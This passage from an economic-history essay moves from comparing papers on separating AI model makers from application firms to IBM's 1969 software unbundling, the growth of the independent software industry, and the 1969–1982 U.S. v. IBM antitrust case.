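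Xu and colleagues include only one application company, so their merged firm has no rival applications to mistreat, which is the problem Besanson studies. Besanson does not let the integrated firm choose a better AI model from outside, a choice that Xu and colleagues do study. Neither paper includes the cost of developing the next generation of AI models, where the loss of joint design would matter most.

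### Where a split would help

The benefit of separation depends largely on how easily customers can switch suppliers. Xu and colleagues mention Cursor, a coding tool that combines models from several developers. A supplier that mistreated such a customer would mostly lose the customer's business to another supplier, so separation would prevent little harm. An application company that has spent a year adapting its product to one model family is easier to exploit.

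The case for separation also depends on whether anyone can detect favouritism. Besanson proposes sending identical requests through a company's own application and through its API, at the same times of day and over several months, and comparing speed and errors. If such audits worked, a neutrality rule would stop favouritism and keep the gains from joint design. But the results would be hard to interpret, because a company's own application adds instructions, stored results and tools that the API doesn't offer, and some of these are legitimate features. The FCC's old argument for a ban is stronger if audits can't reliably detect favouritism.

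Separating models from applications carries little risk of a double markup where many applications compete, as they do in coding tools. Separating cloud companies from models is riskier, because both sides have only a few large firms and each could add its own markup. Such firms normally avoid this through long contracts in which the customer promises to spend a fixed sum in return for a lower price per unit. Ramzanali's sample bill would create the conditions for a double markup and, by prohibiting discounts for such promises, make it harder to avoid.

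## What IBM unbundled in 1969 and why

IBM in the 1960s was the kind of supplier these theories describe. Most business programs ran on its machines, and it gave its own programs away in competition with the few companies that sold them. In June 1969 it announced that it would charge for many of its programs. Ramzanali and other advocates of separating AI companies cite IBM as evidence that antitrust pressure can open up a computer market. The strength of that evidence depends on whether antitrust pressure led IBM to unbundle and on how much IBM gave up.

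### What one price bought

A company that wanted a computer usually leased one from IBM, and the rent also covered repairs, courses for the customer's staff and programs lent from a library. It also covered help from systems engineers, technical staff who worked alongside the salespeople and helped design the customer's payroll or billing system. Burton Grad, who worked on IBM's software from 1960 to 1978, describes this arrangement in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Burton Grad (IBM)* (2007). The practice dated from IBM's punched-card business, and Grad recalls that every other computer maker did the same.

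IBM sorted its program library into four types. Its product divisions wrote Type I, which included operating systems. The Data Processing Division, which dealt with American business customers, wrote Type II. Systems engineers wrote Type III programs for individual customers, and IBM passed them on without promising that they worked. Customers wrote Type IV and let IBM distribute it. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Hugh Williams and Burton Grad* (1985), Williams, a technical adviser in the division that developed IBM's systems, says that systems engineers working with customers did most of the programming. Grad jokes that for small machines IBM mainly needed a long catalogue to show buyers what a computer could do.

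IBM valued programs because they helped sell machines. Oil companies relied on linear programming, a method of finding the cheapest plan that satisfies many constraints, and would not have bought IBM's new computers without a good program for it. Grad assembled about 15 people, some of them from three oil companies, to write one, and IBM gave it away. IBM had got an earlier version from C-E-I-R, a company that sold computing time. C-E-I-R had ordered five or six of IBM's most powerful machines and could not pay for them, so IBM let it cancel the order in exchange for the program.

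### Compatible machines and the cost of software

Until 1964, a program written for one IBM model often would not run on another. That year IBM announced the System/360, a family of machines of different sizes that could run the same programs, so a customer could move to a larger machine and keep its software. According to Showalter and Edelson's *Captured Innovation*, IBM wanted a single design partly to hold down its development and maintenance costs. The machines sold very well, and IBM's yearly net earnings rose from $431 million in 1964 to $934 million in 1969.

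Compatibility also made it easier to sell one program many times. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Martin A. Goetz* (1985), Goetz describes how his company, Applied Data Research (ADR), learned this from Autoflow, which drew a flowchart from a finished program. ADR offered to write it for the computer maker RCA, which declined to spend $25,000. ADR built it anyway, but few companies owned the RCA machine. ADR then rewrote Autoflow, first for an older IBM model and later for the System/360, and sold more than 2,000 copies of the two IBM versions.

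IBM had to supply software for its whole range of computers. Williams recalls teams in New York State, California, England and Germany writing one operating system for large machines, another for small ones and separate software for the smallest model. IBM also tried to build a time-sharing system, to let many people use one computer at once. It came out months late, and IBM decided to abandon it. Watts Humphrey, who ran IBM's programming development, puts the cost at about $30 million in InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 10*.

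Customers saw none of this on their bills, but their own costs rose too. In July 1968 L. K. White, a CIA official, sent IBM's president a note on why the agency's spending on software maintenance for its System/360 machines kept growing after years of experience with them (*Letter to Mr. T. V. Learson from L. K. White*, 1968). White's office had asked for the explanation.

### What the law already required of IBM

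American courts had already ruled against IBM for tying, which means selling one product on condition that the buyer also takes another. In the early 1930s IBM had about 85% of the market for tabulating machines, which counted and sorted data stored as holes in cards. Showalter and Edelson report that IBM would lease the machines but not sell them, and that customers had to buy their cards from IBM or pay a higher rent. The Justice Department sued in 1932, a federal court ruled against the tie in 1935, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1936. IBM had argued that poor cards would make its machines fail. The Court answered that IBM could require cards of a certain quality without requiring customers to buy its own.

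The bundle of the 1960s resembled the card leases, since a dominant machine maker was again linking a second product to its machines, but it made it harder to compete with IBM. Tabulator customers paid a higher rent if they bought someone else's cards, while computer customers had already paid for IBM's programs in their rent, so another company's program had to compete with one that seemed free.

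The government sued again in 1952, and IBM settled in January 1956 by accepting a consent decree. IBM had to offer its machines for sale as well as for lease, license its patents, and put its service bureaus, which processed customers' data for a fee, into a separate subsidiary. IBM owned this subsidiary, the Service Bureau Corporation, until selling it in 1973, although Showalter and Edelson call the separation a spin-off. At the Computer History Museum's *ADAPSO Reunion Workshop* (2002), a meeting of computer services industry veterans, Grad explained that the separation arose from concern that the bureaus were steering customers towards IBM's hardware.

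The Department of Justice (1995) was still discussing which parts of the decree to end, including IBM's duty to offer used equipment for sale. But the decree's main terms did not require IBM to price software separately, and the computer maker Control Data failed when it tried to enforce the old judgments against IBM in the computer market. IBM's legal danger in 1968 therefore came mainly from the antitrust statutes, under which a competitor that won could collect three times its losses.

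### From December 1968 to January 1970

By 1968 the Justice Department had been investigating IBM for some time. Control Data sued IBM that year, accusing it of announcing machines that did not exist to stop customers from buying Control Data's. Showalter and Edelson date the suit to 1969, but Grad and other accounts date it to 1968. By about November, according to Grad, lawyers had convinced IBM's chairman, Thomas Watson Jr., that the bundle would not survive in court. In December, Watson set up a task force of more than 100 people to work out separate prices, and IBM said publicly that it would announce them by mid-1969. The interviews do not give the day of Control Data's suit, so it is unclear from them whether Watson made his decision before or after it.

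The Justice Department sued IBM on 17 January 1969, three days before the Johnson administration left office. It alleged, among other things, that IBM held back an independent software industry by quoting a single price for hardware, software and support. *U.S. Accuses I.B.M. of Monopolizing Computer Market* reported that IBM had already indicated it would change some pricing practices by mid-year, "probably including those complained of in today's suit". This is better evidence for the order of events than any later recollection, because it predates the argument over why IBM unbundled.

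ADR brought its own suit in April 1969. Grad told the 2002 workshop that by then the task force had more or less decided to charge for all application programs (those that do a particular job for the user) and was arguing about the rest. IBM announced the new terms on 23 June, and they took effect on 1 January 1970. Customers who already had a program could keep it without paying, and IBM honoured its salespeople's promises of free programs. IBM licensed the priced programs worldwide from the start but waited about a year before charging for services in most countries outside the United States.

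### What IBM charged for and what it kept in the package

| Part of the package | Before 1970 | From 1 January 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | One price covered everything in this column | Price 3% lower |
| Operating systems, and an assembler for maintaining them | Included | Still included, in part until the late 1970s |
| Most programming languages, sorting and other utility programs | Included | Separate charge |
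| Application programs, and the systems programs CICS and IMS | Included | Separate charge |
| Systems engineers' help | Included | Separate charge |
| Training courses | Included | Separate charge |
| Large programming projects | Often included, though government customers already paid | Contract price |

IBM began with 17 priced programs, and Grad thinks only a few of them did well. The two great successes were CICS, which lets many terminals use a computer's records at the same time, and IMS, which manages databases. IBM had almost no idea what they were worth. Its marketing staff would support a forecast of only about 40 sales of CICS, and the company priced it low, but IBM eventually had about 15,000 copies in use. Each program also had to be profitable on its own, which Williams describes as a legal constraint. This made it harder for IBM to use its earnings from machines to undersell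 software companies.

The 3% cut in hardware prices caused an outcry. Press guesses about a fair cut had run as high as 40 or 50%. In InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 14*, Humphrey recalls telling a conference in Edinburgh before IBM's announcement that 3% was about the most the company's costs could justify, because programmers made up less than 3% of its staff.

Humphrey's calculation left out the marketing staff, which at IBM included systems engineers. Grad puts marketing costs, including the engineers, at about 20% of the price of a machine. Luanne Johnson, who had read some 150 articles on the subject, found that many commentators put software and services together at 10 to 15% of cost. A customer paying $20,000 a month for a machine would have saved $600 under the new terms, which would not have bought much of an engineer's time. A customer that used little help saved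 slightly, while one that relied on IBM's engineers probably paid more for the same service.

Many customers refused to pay IBM's new rates for systems engineers to do routine coding. The engineers had told the task force that they did no programming, but it took up 20 to 30% of their time. IBM had to change its rules, and independent firms took much of the work.

IBM kept its operating systems free, and its staff called the boundary between free and separately priced software "the line". IBM named everything on the free side System Control Programs and defined them as software a customer needed to run the machine at all. Staff compared them to the tyres on a new car. Williams also gives a more commercial reason: an open market in operating systems would have been disastrous for hardware sales. Grad says no underlying theory supported the line. He and his colleagues expected a lawsuit to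 overturn it within three to five years, but it lasted until the late 1970s.

Until then, software companies still had to compete with free programs wherever IBM treated a function as part of its free system software. ADR had developed ROSCOE, which let programmers write code at a terminal. IBM then announced that its operating system would include, at no charge, a time-sharing option called TSO that did some of the same things. ADR's suit came to cover such products, and in August 1970 the two companies settled for $1.4 million in cash and $600,000 in guaranteed revenue, but IBM continued to give TSO away.

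The free operating systems also caused IBM trouble. IBM did not license or copyright them, so leasing companies and makers of compatible machines could benefit from them. Grad thinks IBM would have been better off charging for them from the beginning.

### The case for a legal cause

Everyone from IBM who has described the decision at length says the company made it for legal reasons. Williams says IBM acted "primarily to avoid a Justice Department suit" and would have waited another five years if it could. Arch McGill, a marketing executive who had long wanted to charge for software, calls unbundling "a legal decision" in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Arch McGill* (1985). Humphrey remembers lawyers warning a committee on software pricing that if a court found IBM to be a monopoly, tying would be illegal even without proof of harm.

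Grad describes two legal fears. Competitors could claim that IBM was tying services to machines, and customers could complain that they paid the same price as other customers but got less help, since IBM gave its engineers' time to whichever account seemed to need it. At the 2002 workshop, Grad said systems engineering had worried the lawyers most. If so, IBM began charging for software partly because it had to charge for engineers' time. The lawyers thought they could not defend free engineering, and once IBM had decided to charge for it, it was hard to justify leaving other services in the package.

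Watson, who made the decision to unbundle, is the most important witness. In *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow*, Wu relies on Watson's 1990 memoir, in which IBM's general counsel, Burke Marshall, calls bundling a glaring violation and says that IBM would lose if it had to defend it. For Wu, this settles why IBM unbundled. Watson's account deserves weight because it was awkward for a former chairman to give after IBM had spent 13 years denying that it had broken the law.

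The other witnesses are less independent than they look. Grad took part in the interviews with both Williams and McGill, and in each one Johnson mentioned Grad's view that the decision was defensive before the witness gave a legal reason for it. Grad was not in the room when Watson decided, and he says he heard about the legal advice from others. He seems to be wrong on at least one detail, since he names Nicholas Katzenbach, a former attorney general, as one of the two lawyers who advised Watson in 1968. Katzenbach was under secretary of state until January 1969 and joined IBM after that. However, Williams worked on the software part of the task force himself, and McGill had argued for pricing on business grounds and could easily have claimed the credit.

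### Costs, competitors and the drift of the industry

In a 1983 history of the industry, the economists Franklin Fisher, James McKie and Richard Mancke argued that IBM mainly wanted to cut the cost of supporting its customers. Fisher had been IBM's chief economic witness in the government's case, and a legal motive would have reflected badly on the company. But IBM did face cost pressure. McGill recalls that software budgets were squeezed, and that his staff got round this by borrowing people from branch offices and research centres and hiding them "all over hell's half acre". He concluded that IBM should charge for programs and judge them by their profits.

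IBM's management rejected unbundling twice, in 1967 and again around the middle of 1968, because it feared that charging for programs would reduce hardware sales and nobody could yet show that software made money. A few months after the second refusal, Watson ordered the company to do it. The business case had not changed much in that time, and software costs cannot have either. The government's investigation was already under way, but Watson now had legal advice that IBM would lose, and a competitor had sued or was about to. Software costs therefore better explain why some people at IBM welcomed the change than why the company made it in December 1968.

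Goetz believes that ADR and other software companies pushed IBM to unbundle by complaining publicly about unfair competition. Their complaints to the Justice Department probably did affect IBM, through the threat of an antitrust case. Goetz and others had described the difficulty of selling against free software for a year or more before the government sued, and the government made the issue part of its case. The companies' lawsuits cannot have been the cause, because ADR's came four months after Watson's decision. Showalter and Edelson overlook the companies' influence when they write that, to their knowledge, no independent software company existed in the United States at the end of 1968. But ADR had sold shares to the public in 1965 and again in 1968.

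Stapp (2020), in *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past*, makes a different objection, that IBM would probably have unbundled anyway. Computer companies have repeatedly combined products and separated them again, as when personal computers displaced mainframes and when Google's Android followed the iPhone. Most of Stapp's examples come from later decades and different products, and he does not discuss what IBM's staff said about 1969. But Watson's motives cannot refute his claim, because it is about what would have happened without the case. Wu accepts that software might have become a separate product anyway and argues only that the case sped this up.

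Some of the IBM evidence supports Stapp. Humphrey remembers that around 1967 everyone expected IBM to start charging for programs. IBM already charged government customers separately for programming, because it had to quote separate prices to win the work. It also started charging for its operating systems in the late 1970s because, as Williams puts it, people had decided to "make a business out of all of it". But no other computer maker had separated its prices by 1969, so competition between them was not forcing the change. Williams's guess of five years, made 16 years later, is the only estimate from inside IBM of how long it would have waited.

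The internal accounts are better evidence of the terms of unbundling than of what IBM would have done without legal pressure. Fear of legal action led IBM to charge separately for services it had always given away. But it kept its operating systems free, which it thought its hardware sales depended on, even though the government had already sued and the task force's own lawyers wanted some systems software priced. IBM offered to price languages and utilities instead, and waited to see whether anyone would sue over the rest.

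## What happened to the software industry afterwards

When IBM's new prices took effect in January 1970, independent firms had been selling programming for about fifteen years. Most wrote programs to order, and very few sold the same program to many customers. Advocates of antitrust action credit unbundling with the growth of the packaged software industry in the 1970s. How much credit it deserves depends on how developed the industry already was and what else contributed to its growth.

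### Contract programmers and a few packages

The Computer Usage Company was probably the first small firm of programmers for hire, according to *Development and Structure of the International Software Industry, 1950-1990* (Campbell-Kelly, 1995). Two founders with IBM experience started it in New York in 1955 with $40,000, which paid a secretary and four programmers who worked in one founder's apartment. The firm did not need its own computer, because it could rent time on one or use the client's. Larger contractors grew out of defence work. The System Development Corporation had 700 programmers working on the American air defence system SAGE when the whole country had an estimated 1,200.

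Many of the early figures come from Lawrence Welke, who published a catalogue of programs for sale and testified in the government's case against IBM. *The U.S. Software Industry* (Steinmueller, 1995) reports his estimate that there were 40 to 50 large independent suppliers and several hundred small ones by 1965, and more than 2,800 firms by 1969. Campbell-Kelly dates the 2,800 figure to 1967. Either way, these firms existed before IBM charged for its programs. In 1969 they earned about $600 million from contract programming and only $20 million to $25 million from products. Customers' own staff did far more programming than these firms did, and Steinmueller calculates that customers bought less than 10% of their software from outside.

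Products often began as by-products of contract work. ADR's flowcharting program Autoflow is generally acknowledged as the first packaged program from an independent company, according to Software Memories' *Setting the record straight* (2007), but people in the trade disagree about how it began. In Goetz's account, RCA declined to pay for it. Lawrence Schoenberg, who worked on RCA's software and later ran the programming firm AGS, remembers in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Lawrence J. Schoenberg* (1985) that RCA was willing to pay but wanted to own the program, and that ADR withdrew to keep the right to resell it. According to Welke in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Lawrence A. Welke* (1986), ADR wrote the program to draw flowcharts it owed the Navy, reused it on other contracts, and thought of selling it only when a government office asked to buy it. If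 Schoenberg is right, at least one firm understood the value of a resaleable program years before IBM unbundled.

In 1964 Informatics, another contractor, bought a business that came with a file management program, an early kind of database that stored records and retrieved them on request. Informatics decided to develop the program into a product called Mark IV, and five companies, including Prudential and Standard Oil, each contributed $100,000 to cover the estimated cost. Informatics began selling Mark IV in 1967 for $30,000 a copy, so it needed about 17 sales to match the estimated development cost, before paying any salespeople.

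### Competing with a free program

Informatics' Mark IV competed with a retrieval program that IBM provided at no charge, so Informatics could charge customers no more than the extra value they got from Mark IV. Suppose a customer would get $25,000 of value from IBM's program and $50,000 from Mark IV, which costs $30,000. The customer gains $25,000 by taking IBM's free program and only $20,000 by buying Mark IV, so Informatics loses the sale. If IBM charges $10,000, the gain from its program falls to $15,000 and the customer buys Mark IV.

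This disadvantage applied only where IBM had a usable program. Grad recalled that IBM offered perhaps a thousand free programs in 1967 and 1968. Schoenberg replied that plenty of companies were still writing their own, even for standard jobs such as sorting.

Some independent firms also struggled as brokers, selling programs that other companies had written for themselves. Atlantic Software, formed in January 1968, found that such programs needed too much rewriting before a second customer could use them, and a similar broker in Los Angeles soon went bankrupt. IBM's decision to charge for software could remove a free competitor, but it could not solve this problem. Firms also did not know what to charge. Welke remembers a common rule that the price should be a tenth of the development cost, though few firms had a standard for what counted as development.

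### A slump, then growth

IBM introduced the new prices at the start of a recession. Welke's seminars on buying and selling software drew 200 to 300 people in 1969 and about a dozen in 1970, by which time his company owed $480,000 more than it owned. Computer Applications, one of the largest programming firms, with revenue of about $42 million, collapsed. Schoenberg blames its expansion into other businesses and says the market did not really recover until 1972 or 1973. He also recalls that unbundling worsened the shortage of programmers, because companies had not budgeted for the courses IBM now charged for and stopped training them.

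The market for software products still grew. In 1971 a market researcher told Welke that software was not an industry because no program had ever sold a million dollars' worth. Welke telephoned the suppliers in his catalogue and found 29 programs that had. According to Campbell-Kelly, 81 vendors were offering 275 packages to life insurance companies alone by 1972. Welke's catalogue grew from 50 vendors and 110 products in January 1967 to 800 vendors and 3,000 products by 1975, according to the IT History Society's *Lawrence (Larry) A. Welke*. Campbell-Kelly thinks the packaged software market took about three years after unbundling to become fully established.

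Steinmueller reproduces estimates that the computer manufacturers' trade association made of American software and service revenue. They cover IBM and the other manufacturers as well as independent firms.

| Revenue in $ million | 1970 | 1975 | 1980 | 1982 | Growth, 1970 to 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software products | 500 | 1,000 | 2,850 | 4,900 | 5.7 times |
| Professional services, such as contract programming | 800 | 2,200 | 4,350 | 5,950 | 5.4 times |
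| Processing customers' data | 1,200 | 3,300 | 10,800 | 12,650 | 9 times |

Software products grew about as fast as professional services over the decade and more slowly than data processing, which unbundling affected much less. Between 1970 and 1975 they grew the slowest of the three. How strongly this counts against unbundling as the main cause of growth depends on the 1970 figure for products, which is probably unreliable. IBM had only 17 priced programs at the start of that year, and Campbell-Kelly puts all sales of packaged software in 1970 at $70 million. If sales started from $70 million, they rose about fourteenfold by 1975 instead of doubling, though some of that rise may come from counting different suppliers in the two years.

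The later figures are more consistent. Campbell-Kelly also puts packaged software at about $1 billion in 1975, and Showalter and Edelson's figure of $2.7 billion for 1980 is close to the trade association's. Showalter and Edelson also count more than 6,000 software companies by 1980.

Unbundling created a market for software, but purchased programs remained a small part of what computers cost to run. In surveys cited by Steinmueller, purchased software made up 0.1% of a computer installation's operating costs in 1967 and 1.4% in 1974. Companies' own analysts and programmers accounted for about a third of those costs in 1970, and their share had barely changed by 1974.

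IBM remained the largest software supplier. In 1980, only four of the hundred largest American data-processing companies earned most of their revenue from software and programming, and their combined revenue was $463 million. IBM's revenue from software and services in 1981 was $4.48 billion, including foreign sales. Grad recalled in 1985 that Goetz put IBM's share of software products alone at 60%. Goetz had competed with IBM for years, but Grad, who had worked there, did not dispute the number. No comparable figure exists for the early 1970s. One estimate puts IBM's software revenue in 1975 at 10% of its total revenue, but that is more than the trade association's figure for the whole American market in software products, so the two cannot be used together to calculate IBM's share.

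Established contractors did not do especially well from selling software packages. The System Development Corporation turned a typesetting system into a product for newspapers and sold about fifteen, most of which needed expensive changes that it had not included in the price. The Computer Usage Company gave up a contracting business worth $10 million a year to sell hardware and software together, lost heavily and went bankrupt in 1986.

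### Databases, from free to priced

Databases were the most active part of the new market, and IBM's own programs there were weak. Before 1970 a customer could use IBM's free retrieval program, write its own or pay for Mark IV. After that IBM charged for its main database program, IMS, so independent vendors could compete with it on price. John Cullinane, a former IBM database expert, had founded a company in 1968 that sold only software products. It later sold IDMS, a database system based on work by Charles Bachman. Cincom, Software AG and, in 1977, the company that became Oracle also entered the market.

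IBM kept much of its advantage after it stopped giving software away. It could lease its software for a few hundred dollars a month, while Software AG asked about a quarter of a million dollars for its program in the early 1970s. At $300 a month, a customer would take more than eight years to pay IBM what Informatics charged upfront for Mark IV. Independents had no access to finance for leasing, so they needed the cash from outright sales. Many customers also already used IBM's programs and had little reason to change, so independents had to win them with better programs.

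Developing a database system could cost as much as $10 million, and a typical one had only a few hundred customers. That kept most of the thousands of small programming firms out of the market. Mark IV succeeded early and passed $100 million in total sales by 1983.

Mark IV's sales are also the best available evidence of when demand took off. Informatics had sold 44 copies by late 1968. Campbell-Kelly describes the growth after unbundling as explosive, with 170 installations by spring 1969, 300 by 1970 and 600 by 1973. But in spring 1969 IBM had only promised to announce new prices, and its competing program was still free. Some customers may have bought Mark IV because they expected to have to pay IBM soon, and Welke says it was evident by the summer of 1968 that IBM would unbundle. Alternatively, the program may already have been catching on, and some buyers may have installed it on more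 than one machine. Either way, Mark IV gained customers faster in the months before IBM charged separately for anything than in the three years after 1970, when it added about 100 installations a year during a recession and a slow recovery.

### Whether unbundling caused the growth

Grad argued to Schoenberg in 1985 that unbundling gave rise to the software product companies, since almost all of them appeared after it. Schoenberg accepted the timing but not that unbundling was the cause. Massarotto (2024) argues similarly to Grad, citing the life insurance packages and the industry's growth after 1969. Showalter and Edelson argue that unbundling also helped for a technical reason. IBM had to define clearer interfaces between its programs to sell them separately, which made it easier for other firms to write compatible software.

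Schoenberg calls unbundling "a highly encouraging event" but doubts that many firms based their decisions on it. He thinks investors' eagerness to buy shares in computer companies in 1967 and 1968 did more to create new firms, and that cheaper hardware did most to enlarge the market. Steinmueller cites an estimate that hardware costs fell by an average of 19% a year between 1954 and 1984, a rate that would cut the cost of a given amount of computing to about an eighth in ten years.

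Campbell-Kelly explains how better hardware could create demand for software packages. During the 1960s computers became roughly a hundred times more powerful, while programmers became at most two or three times more productive. A program large enough to make full use of the new machines cost more than most companies could recover from their own use of it, so it made sense for ten or a hundred customers to share the cost. This demand would have grown whether or not IBM charged for its programs.

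Steinmueller treats unbundling as one of three events that helped independent software firms. The other two were the arrival of IBM's compatible System/360 machines and of the minicomputer, a smaller and much cheaper machine for organisations that could not afford a mainframe. American shipments of minicomputers rose from 6,060 in 1970 to 105,870 in 1980, while mainframe shipments rose from 5,700 to 9,900.

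However, having many more machines did not by itself lead to many more packages. In 1977 the trade magazine *Datamation* asked computer users which packaged programs they had. Of the 192 programs that at least five users mentioned and whose machine type was clear, 138 ran on mainframes, 20 on IBM's small business machines and only 19 on other minicomputers. Companies used minicomputers for such varied jobs that few needed the same program. This supports the view that packaged software depended on a large group of customers with compatible machines and similar needs, so unbundling would probably have achieved much less without the System/360.

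Several other computer makers kept their software free for a few years after 1970, hoping to win customers from IBM. If unbundling was the main cause of the growth in independent software, that growth should have been faster for IBM's machines than for theirs. Nobody seems to have made this comparison, and it would be hard to interpret because IBM had two thirds to three quarters of the mainframe market, so software firms would have written for its machines first anyway.

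Europe is a more useful comparison, because IBM charged for its programs there from the same date. Europe had established contractors, including SEMA in France and Logica in Britain, and some large users, such as the airline Alitalia, began to sell programs they had written for themselves. Yet American firms came to dominate the world market. Steinmueller lists unbundling among the American advantages, but it can't explain the difference, because IBM charged for its programs in both places. Other items on his list, such as early computer science education and the size of the home market, explain it better. So does federal support, especially from the military, which was crucial to the industry's early development according to *The Federal Government Role in the Development of the American Software Industry*. Campbell-Kelly thinks that the SAGE project trained the programmers on whom American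 leadership later depended.

No study appears to isolate the effect of unbundling from these other changes. Steinmueller thinks it is impossible to separate them, and Campbell-Kelly found little hard data on the industry from before 1980. Campbell-Kelly thinks a thriving packaged software industry would have developed eventually, and that IBM sped it up by changing software "almost overnight" from something free into something people bought. Schoenberg agreed that unbundling changed how people thought about paying for software. Williams guessed that IBM would otherwise have waited another five years, which gives a rough idea of how much time unbundling may have saved.

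### New firms, new ideas and IBM's share of computers

The evidence that unbundling changed the industry is strongest for the entry of firms that sold products. The total number of software firms had already risen from several hundred to perhaps 2,800 by 1969, and it roughly doubled in the following decade. The number of vendors in Welke's catalogue grew sixteenfold between 1967 and 1975. Some of that increase came from the new catalogue becoming better known, but the industry did shift from contracts to products. It later consolidated. Computer Associates, which began in 1976 with a sorting program for IBM mainframes, had bought fifteen companies by 1987 and later bought both ADR and Cullinane's firm.

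The effect on innovation is harder to judge. The most striking example is Oracle, which built its product on an idea that an IBM researcher had published and that IBM took about a decade to bring to market. Showalter and Edelson see this as innovation that IBM had held back. But Autoflow, Mark IV and Cullinane's company all predate unbundling, and customers in the 1970s often complained about the quality of their software. Counting products does not show how many were new or better. Patents are also of little help, because the first American patent on a program dates only from 1968. Economists have measured what happened to telephone patents after the break-up of AT&T, but there is no equivalent study for software.

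IBM's share of computer sales changed much less than the software market did, and how far it fell depends on how the market is defined. Stapp quotes the law professor Richard Epstein, who puts the share at about 50% in 1969 and 37% in 1982 and attributes the fall to IBM keeping its prices high during the government's case. IBM still took about 56% of the combined data-processing revenue of ten large American makers in 1981, based on *Datamation* figures that Steinmueller reproduces. Some of the decline in any broad measure reflects new kinds of computer. Minicomputers rose from about 12% of the combined value of American mainframe and minicomputer shipments in 1970 to 41% in 1980, so IBM's share could fall even if it kept all its mainframe customers. The economist Robert Crandall and the computer scientist Charles Jackson also attribute the change in the market to new technology, and doubt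 that unbundling or a break-up would have mattered, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Innovation Effective in Addressing Competition Concerns* (2011).

There was also little reason to expect independent software to weaken IBM's hold on mainframes, because every good program that ran on the System/360 made the machine more useful, and IBM earned the rent. A more direct threat came from companies that built machines able to run the same software. Gene Amdahl, the System/360's chief architect, left IBM in 1970 to start one. These companies could use IBM's operating systems, which IBM had refused to charge for. The free operating systems probably did more to expose IBM's mainframes to competition than the programs it had begun to sell.

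## The monopoly case of 1969 to 1982 and how it changed IBM

According to Wu, Thomas Watson hoped that charging separately for software would bring a quick settlement with the government. Instead, the Justice Department pursued IBM for almost thirteen years and then dropped the case without a verdict. If the case opened the computer industry to competition after 1969, it did so by changing how IBM behaved while it was a defendant.

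### The charges

The government alleged that IBM had kept a monopoly of "general purpose digital computers" by excluding competitors. Its lawyers listed the conduct in a 1974 filing, which the Justice Department's *United States' Memorandum on the 1969 Case* (1995) summarises. They objected to IBM giving away software or selling it with its machines at a single price, although IBM had largely changed that practice in 1970.

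The government's lawyers also objected to certain low-priced products, which they called "fighting machines". They alleged that IBM expected unusually low profits from these machines and introduced them mainly to stop customers from buying competing products where it was losing ground. Competition should normally produce low prices, so the charge depended heavily on IBM's motives.

Another charge was that IBM announced some products when it had reason to think it could not deliver them on time. A customer who expects a better IBM machine next year may put off buying a competitor's, even if the IBM machine never arrives. *IBM-CDC Antitrust Drama*, a personal research page, gives the example of the 6600, a very fast computer that Control Data announced in 1963. The next year IBM announced a competing machine, the System/360 Model 92, which it never built. Sales of the 6600 reportedly dropped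 while customers waited. But three technical papers described the Model 92's design, so IBM may have meant to build it.

The government asked the court to break IBM into several smaller companies. That would have reduced IBM's share of the computer market without necessarily separating hardware from software.

### Which computers counted

To prove a monopoly, the government had to define the market. It estimated that IBM took about 70% of yearly revenue from general purpose computers. *The Arc of Monopoly* (Picker, 2019) cites 1967 press reports that give the same figure and put the next largest company, Honeywell, at 7.4%. IBM wanted a much broader market covering data processing generally.

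The case depended heavily on how the market was defined. According to *System Error* (Levy and Welzer, 1985), IBM had 31% of the American revenue of the hundred largest data-processing companies in 1979, but 69% of mainframe sales in 1981. American courts often find monopoly power at 70% of a market, but not normally at a third.

Franklin Fisher, who testified for IBM, argued that the computer industry had been competitive throughout. *A Tale of Two EC Cases* (Vickers, 2008) sets out his reasoning. Fisher held that IBM "had no monopoly to protect", so its bundling could not have been a way to protect one. He also thought that competitors would punish a bundle that customers disliked. For example, if IBM built more memory into its processors than customers wanted, Gene Amdahl's company could sell them a compatible processor with less. Fisher later testified for the government against Microsoft,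 whose bundling he thought made business sense only as a way to protect a monopoly.

IBM's broad market definition takes too little account of the cost of switching. Vickers points out that the System/360 made it cheap to move from one IBM machine to another, so leaving for an incompatible machine became relatively more expensive. As companies wrote more programs for IBM's design, customers had still more reason to stay. A maker of minicomputers could therefore earn a lot of data-processing revenue without being a realistic alternative for a bank whose ledgers ran on a System/360. Vickers concludes that IBM did have market power for a time, which carries some weight because he had once been a very junior economist on IBM's side in a European case. Economists had barely begun to study these effects in 1980. By then, smaller computers were becoming real alternatives to mainframes, so IBM's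 definition became more plausible the longer the case lasted.

### Six years of preparation and six of trial

Preparation for trial took more than six years. Little happened in the first half of that time, according to Feder (1982), *End of Action on I.B.M. Follows Erosion of its Dominant Position*. Judge David Edelstein then heard the case without a jury from 19 May 1975 to 1 June 1981. One government witness testified for more than six months. On other days, lawyers read depositions (sworn statements taken outside court) into the record.

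Wu says the government's presentation filled 104,000 pages of transcript, though Levy and Welzer give that number for the whole litigation. Wu also says IBM called 856 witnesses. Most of them must have testified by deposition, because History of Information's *The Antitrust Case, U.S. v. IBM, is Tried and Eventually Withdrawn* reports that only 87 of the more than 950 witnesses in the case testified in court.

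According to a passage that Stapp quotes, by the start of the trial more than half of the practices the government complained of involved products that had not existed in 1969. IBM tried to have the judge removed for bias, but an appeals court refused in February 1980. At the time, IBM predicted that the trial might run into 1984.

The law professor Robert Bork called the case the "antitrust division's Vietnam", and the legal writer Steven Brill called it a farce. However, the Reagan administration put the government's costs at no more than $13.4 million, which is less than IBM earned in an average week of 1969. IBM would not disclose its own costs. The critics' complaint about the delay is stronger, because after 13 years no court had decided whether IBM had broken the law.

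### The competitors' own suits

Private companies' suits against IBM ended sooner than the government's case. The table shows the main ones, most of them filed by makers of equipment that customers could attach to IBM's mainframes.

| Company | Main complaint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control Data | Conduct in the market for large computers | Settled in 1973 |
| Telex | Price cuts on IBM equipment | Won $260 million in 1973, lost on appeal in 1975 |
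| CalComp | Redesigned IBM products | Lost on appeal in 1979 |
| Memorex | Late disclosure of how IBM's equipment connected | Lost on appeal in 1980 |
| Transamerica | Price cuts on IBM equipment | Lost in 1979 and on appeal in 1983 |

Control Data sued IBM in December 1968 and built a large database on IBM's conduct. It was also helping the Justice Department, which hoped to use the database in its own case. When Control Data settled, it handed the database to IBM, which immediately destroyed it.

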